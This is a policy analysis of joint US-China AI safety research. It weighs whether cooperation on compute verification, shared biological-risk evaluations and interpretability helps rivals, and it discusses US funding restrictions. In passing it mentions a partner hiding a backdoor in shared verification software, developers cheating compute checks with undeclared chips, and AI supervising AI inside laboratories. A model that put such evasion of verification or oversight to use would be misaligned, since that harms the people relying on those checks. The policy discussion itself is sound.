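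A safety method can make a rival confident enough to run more AI systems, and a large enough increase would cancel out the benefit. Suppose the rival runs 100 systems, each with a 2% chance of a serious accident in a year, so that it can expect two accidents a year. A method that halves the risk would reduce this to one if the number of systems stayed the same, but if the rival expanded to 300 systems, it could expect three. Halving the risk reduces expected accidents only if the number of systems less than doubles.

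Helping with safety therefore makes most sense when the rival would deploy its systems with or without that help. Some developers seem willing to deploy without adequate safeguards. The 2026 contributors warned that companies were close to releasing open-weight models that might help with biological attacks, without effective safeguards against misuse. Better safeguards will not do much to speed up a company that does not wait for them. A military may be more cautious about a system that could hit its own troops, so better reliability could have more effect on whether it deploys the system.

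RAND gives no example of a Chinese military system that benefited from joint safety research. Any military benefit would depend on the safety method. Training a model to refuse requests about weapons makes it less useful to an army, but a method that keeps a vision system accurate in bad weather could help an army aim its weapons.

A common reply is that Chinese researchers are skilled enough to discover most of these methods themselves. RAND accepts this but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. The 2026 Singapore Consensus estimated that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. With a gap that small, a secret that saved a developer three months would be valuable. But RLHF has been public since 2017 and Chinese developers already use it, so discussing the basic method with them gives away almost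 nothing. RAND's argument is strongest for methods that are both unpublished and useful for building better models.

### Four risks and four kinds of research

Bucknall and colleagues offer a way to separate safer projects from riskier ones. They ask whether a joint project could:

- advance AI capabilities everywhere, including harmful ones
- help the rival's capabilities more than one's own
- expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in power grids or computer networks
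- give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They apply these questions to four kinds of safety work. Verification mechanisms check claims about an AI system or the resources behind it. Protocols are agreed procedures and definitions, such as rules for reporting incidents. Infrastructure includes shared computers and testing software. Evaluations measure what a model can do. Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals would find it less challenging to work together on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations.

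Verification ranks well for joint work because it usually confirms something a developer has already claimed. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with certified sensors. All parties had agreed on the sensors' resolution in advance, which limited the detail observers could gather. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, though a country can use standards talks to favour its own companies.

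Shared infrastructure is riskier because computers bought for safety experiments can also train other models. Evaluations can reveal how to draw out a model's full ability. For example, testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers, and developers later built the same idea into their products.

Bucknall and colleagues based the ranking on reasoned judgement. They did not calculate scores or weigh the benefits of each kind of work, and they say rivals should not necessarily avoid the two harder areas. Two of them also worked for the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues with Chinese scientists and has an interest in finding topics for these dialogues.

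### The criteria applied to three projects

Bucknall and colleagues did not rate the three projects below. Their criteria suggest these answers:

| Risk | Verifying computing use | Shared test for dangerous biological knowledge | Interpretability on an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances AI everywhere | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Helps the rival more | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |
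| Exposes other secrets | Possible | Likely if partners write the questions together | Unlikely |
| Gives a partner a chance to do harm | Possible | Small, unless it includes access to private models | Small |

**Verifying computing use.** Two governments might agree to notify each other before a company trains a model with more than a certain amount of computing. An inspector could estimate the amount from

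total operations = number of chips × operations per second × share of time in useful work × seconds of training

With 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second and do useful work 40% of the time, a 90-day run takes about 3 × 10^25 operations. A rival can easily check this arithmetic and would learn little from it about how to build a better model. Confirming that the figures are true is harder. If the developer had connected another 2,000 undeclared chips elsewhere, the real total would be 20% higher.

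Inspectors who visited a data centre could learn about its chips and security systems. A partner who helped write the checking tool might leave a hidden flaw that let its own side cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also point to designs that sit outside the chip and do not depend on its details. American and Chinese engineers could test a method on ordinary chips at a neutral site before either country allowed inspections of its best data centres, as scientists in Kazakhstan once tested their seismometers with chemical explosions.

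Publishing a method is less useful here than working on it together, because a country may not trust a monitoring device that its rival designed alone, however good the accompanying paper is. Bucknall and colleagues similarly argue that joint development could increase trust in a tool and help make it compatible with both countries' equipment.

A shared test for dangerous biological knowledge would let American and Chinese developers compare results and agree on the score at which a model needs extra safeguards. Testers can ask a model expert-level questions about laboratory work, or run an "uplift study", which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

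But to write good questions, biologists have to identify the steps that most often defeat someone trying to make a weapon. The finished test would be a list of those steps, and a malicious developer could use the scores as a target. The signatories of the London dialogue chose biological misuse as a subject on which both countries could agree, yet by these criteria it is one of the hardest to work on together.

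The countries could instead agree on the format of the test and the meaning of the scores, while keeping their questions secret. Each could then test the other's public models with its own questions, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Bucknall and colleagues also cite early experiments with secure systems that run a test without revealing the questions. The results would be harder to compare than those from one common test.

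Suppose an American and a Chinese interpretability researcher work together to study how a downloadable model represents deception. Anyone can already inspect the model's files, so the project should expose few secrets. Each researcher can use a separate copy, so neither has much chance to interfere with the other's work.

The main concern is that researchers from the two countries might discover a more efficient way to design models while working together on safety. If they publish, both countries can use the discovery, but the country with fewer chips may benefit more. Refusing to work together would not prevent this, since two Americans who published the same result would help China just as much. The designers of the H3 architecture, for example, learned about the copying mechanism from a published paper. Joint work adds risk mainly through what the partners tell each other before publication,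 including anything they never publish.

### What publication and open models can replace

Safety methods have spread between the two countries without any joint project. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which evaluates leading models in seven areas of risk. Its researchers also said their tests had weaknesses, for example that a fixed set of questions can't capture what a model might help someone do over a long period. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an assessment that the laboratory's evaluations had become more similar to American and British ones and used shared methods.

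It is hard to know how much of this came from reading and how much from contact. Staff from Shanghai AI Laboratory attended the Singapore meeting three months before their report appeared, and they were probably reading the American and British work as well. Copying a method is easier than getting companies to use it. According to the same review, Chinese companies acknowledged tests for dangerous capabilities but had not adopted them systematically.

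Chinese developers have continued to publish. In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.AI, a leading Chinese AI company, released *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), an English-language guide to managing the risks of open models. Z.AI has been on the Entity List since January 2025, but an American researcher can still read the guide, criticise it in public or test its advice.

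Open-weight models make even more contact unnecessary. An American group can download a Chinese model, try to remove its safeguards and examine how it works inside, without asking the company. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in 2025. Chinese researchers can do the same with American open models, but not with the leading closed ones, which outsiders can usually reach only through a company's website or software. Chinese researchers therefore lose more when personal contact ends.

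Papers and model files do not reveal everything a safety researcher would want to know. Outsiders cannot see the full training data, the tests a company ran but chose not to report, or how the company monitors the model in use. The 2026 Singapore Consensus warns that companies increasingly use AI to supervise other AI inside their laboratories, and that their staff may struggle to understand the supervision. A researcher in another country could not learn about this supervision by studying a downloaded model.

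Test results can also be hard to interpret without talking to the people who produced them. An AI agent's score may depend on the tools it has, how long it can work and how the testers define success. The 2026 contributors recommend that testers report all of these. If an American and a Chinese group still got different results for the same model, a few days of working together might reveal that one had given it better tools. Careful written reports could also explain many such differences if both groups published enough detail.

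Researchers often deliberately leave details out of publications on biological and cyber risks. Publication is a good substitute for direct contact on an ordinary jailbreak defence, but a poor one for a dangerous-capability test whose questions are secret. Security officials have the most reason to restrict contact on the topics where publication is a poor substitute. Verification is the clearest exception, because joint work on it would add trust without requiring the partners to share how to build a weapon or a better model.

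### Restrictions by institution and exemptions for safety

Most American lists barely reflect these differences. Bucknall and colleagues found that existing checks can cover the subject of the research as well as the partner, but seldom the details of a particular technology. Because Shanghai Jiao Tong University is on the Section 1286 list, a joint project with it on verifying computing use could not receive a Pentagon grant without a waiver. The list would not prevent a study with an unlisted university on drawing out a model's biological knowledge, although export controls or other rules might.

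The restrictions mostly affect experiments, which need grants and equipment. Professors can help write a research agenda with people from a listed institution without using a federal grant, which may be one reason this kind of work has continued.

Gallo and colleagues recommended exempting early-stage research from security rules. A narrower exemption could cover safety projects that score well on Bucknall and colleagues' criteria, such as public verification tools and common definitions of incidents. RAND favours tighter limits, with talks on risk management, red lines and incident reporting. It thinks the United States could learn from China, where all three AI regulations that existed in January 2025 required some form of incident reporting. Neither RAND nor Bucknall and colleagues proposed an exemption from the funding bans, which were only just beginning.

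Research that counts as "safety" work can also improve a model's capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, would qualify as safety research under most definitions. Researchers who wanted money for a joint project would also have good reason to describe the project as safety research. Officials could reduce the problem by judging each project on what the partners would exchange. They might require the partners to publish their results, work only with public models and not share unpublished ways of improving a model's performance.

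Such conditions would not satisfy someone who distrusts the partner institution. Researchers talk about more than the topic of their grant, and visitors may see other work in the same building. A partner with military ties could use a harmless project to find out who knows what, or to recruit someone. Working remotely on public code would limit that danger, but researchers would also share less of the tacit knowledge that makes contact valuable. The government might reasonably exempt a video call about a public testing tool but refuse to fund a six-month laboratory visit.

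Officials would also need technical staff to make these decisions, and would have to revise the decisions as AI changes. Bucknall and colleagues note that precautions suitable for AI in the early 2000s may no longer be enough. A list of institutions is cheaper to enforce, and universities can check it quickly. If a safety review took a year, many researchers would probably drop their Chinese partners rather than wait.

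Some defenders of open science could instead object that a safety exemption might encourage officials to treat other publishable research as forbidden by default, even though fundamental research is already supposed to be open under NSDD-189. The exemption could also leave out work that later turns out to matter for safety. Congress could avoid some of these problems by narrowing the bans for all low-risk research, but that would be harder to pass than an exemption limited to AI safety.

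An American exemption would not help a Chinese partner who needed permission to travel or to share unpublished code. It also would not reassure scientists who fear that investigators will notice the contact and ignore what it was about. An agency could reassure them by approving a project in writing before it began and promising not to hold the approved contact against them in later grant decisions. The scientists would still have to report their foreign jobs and money, and the agency could withdraw its approval if the work changed.
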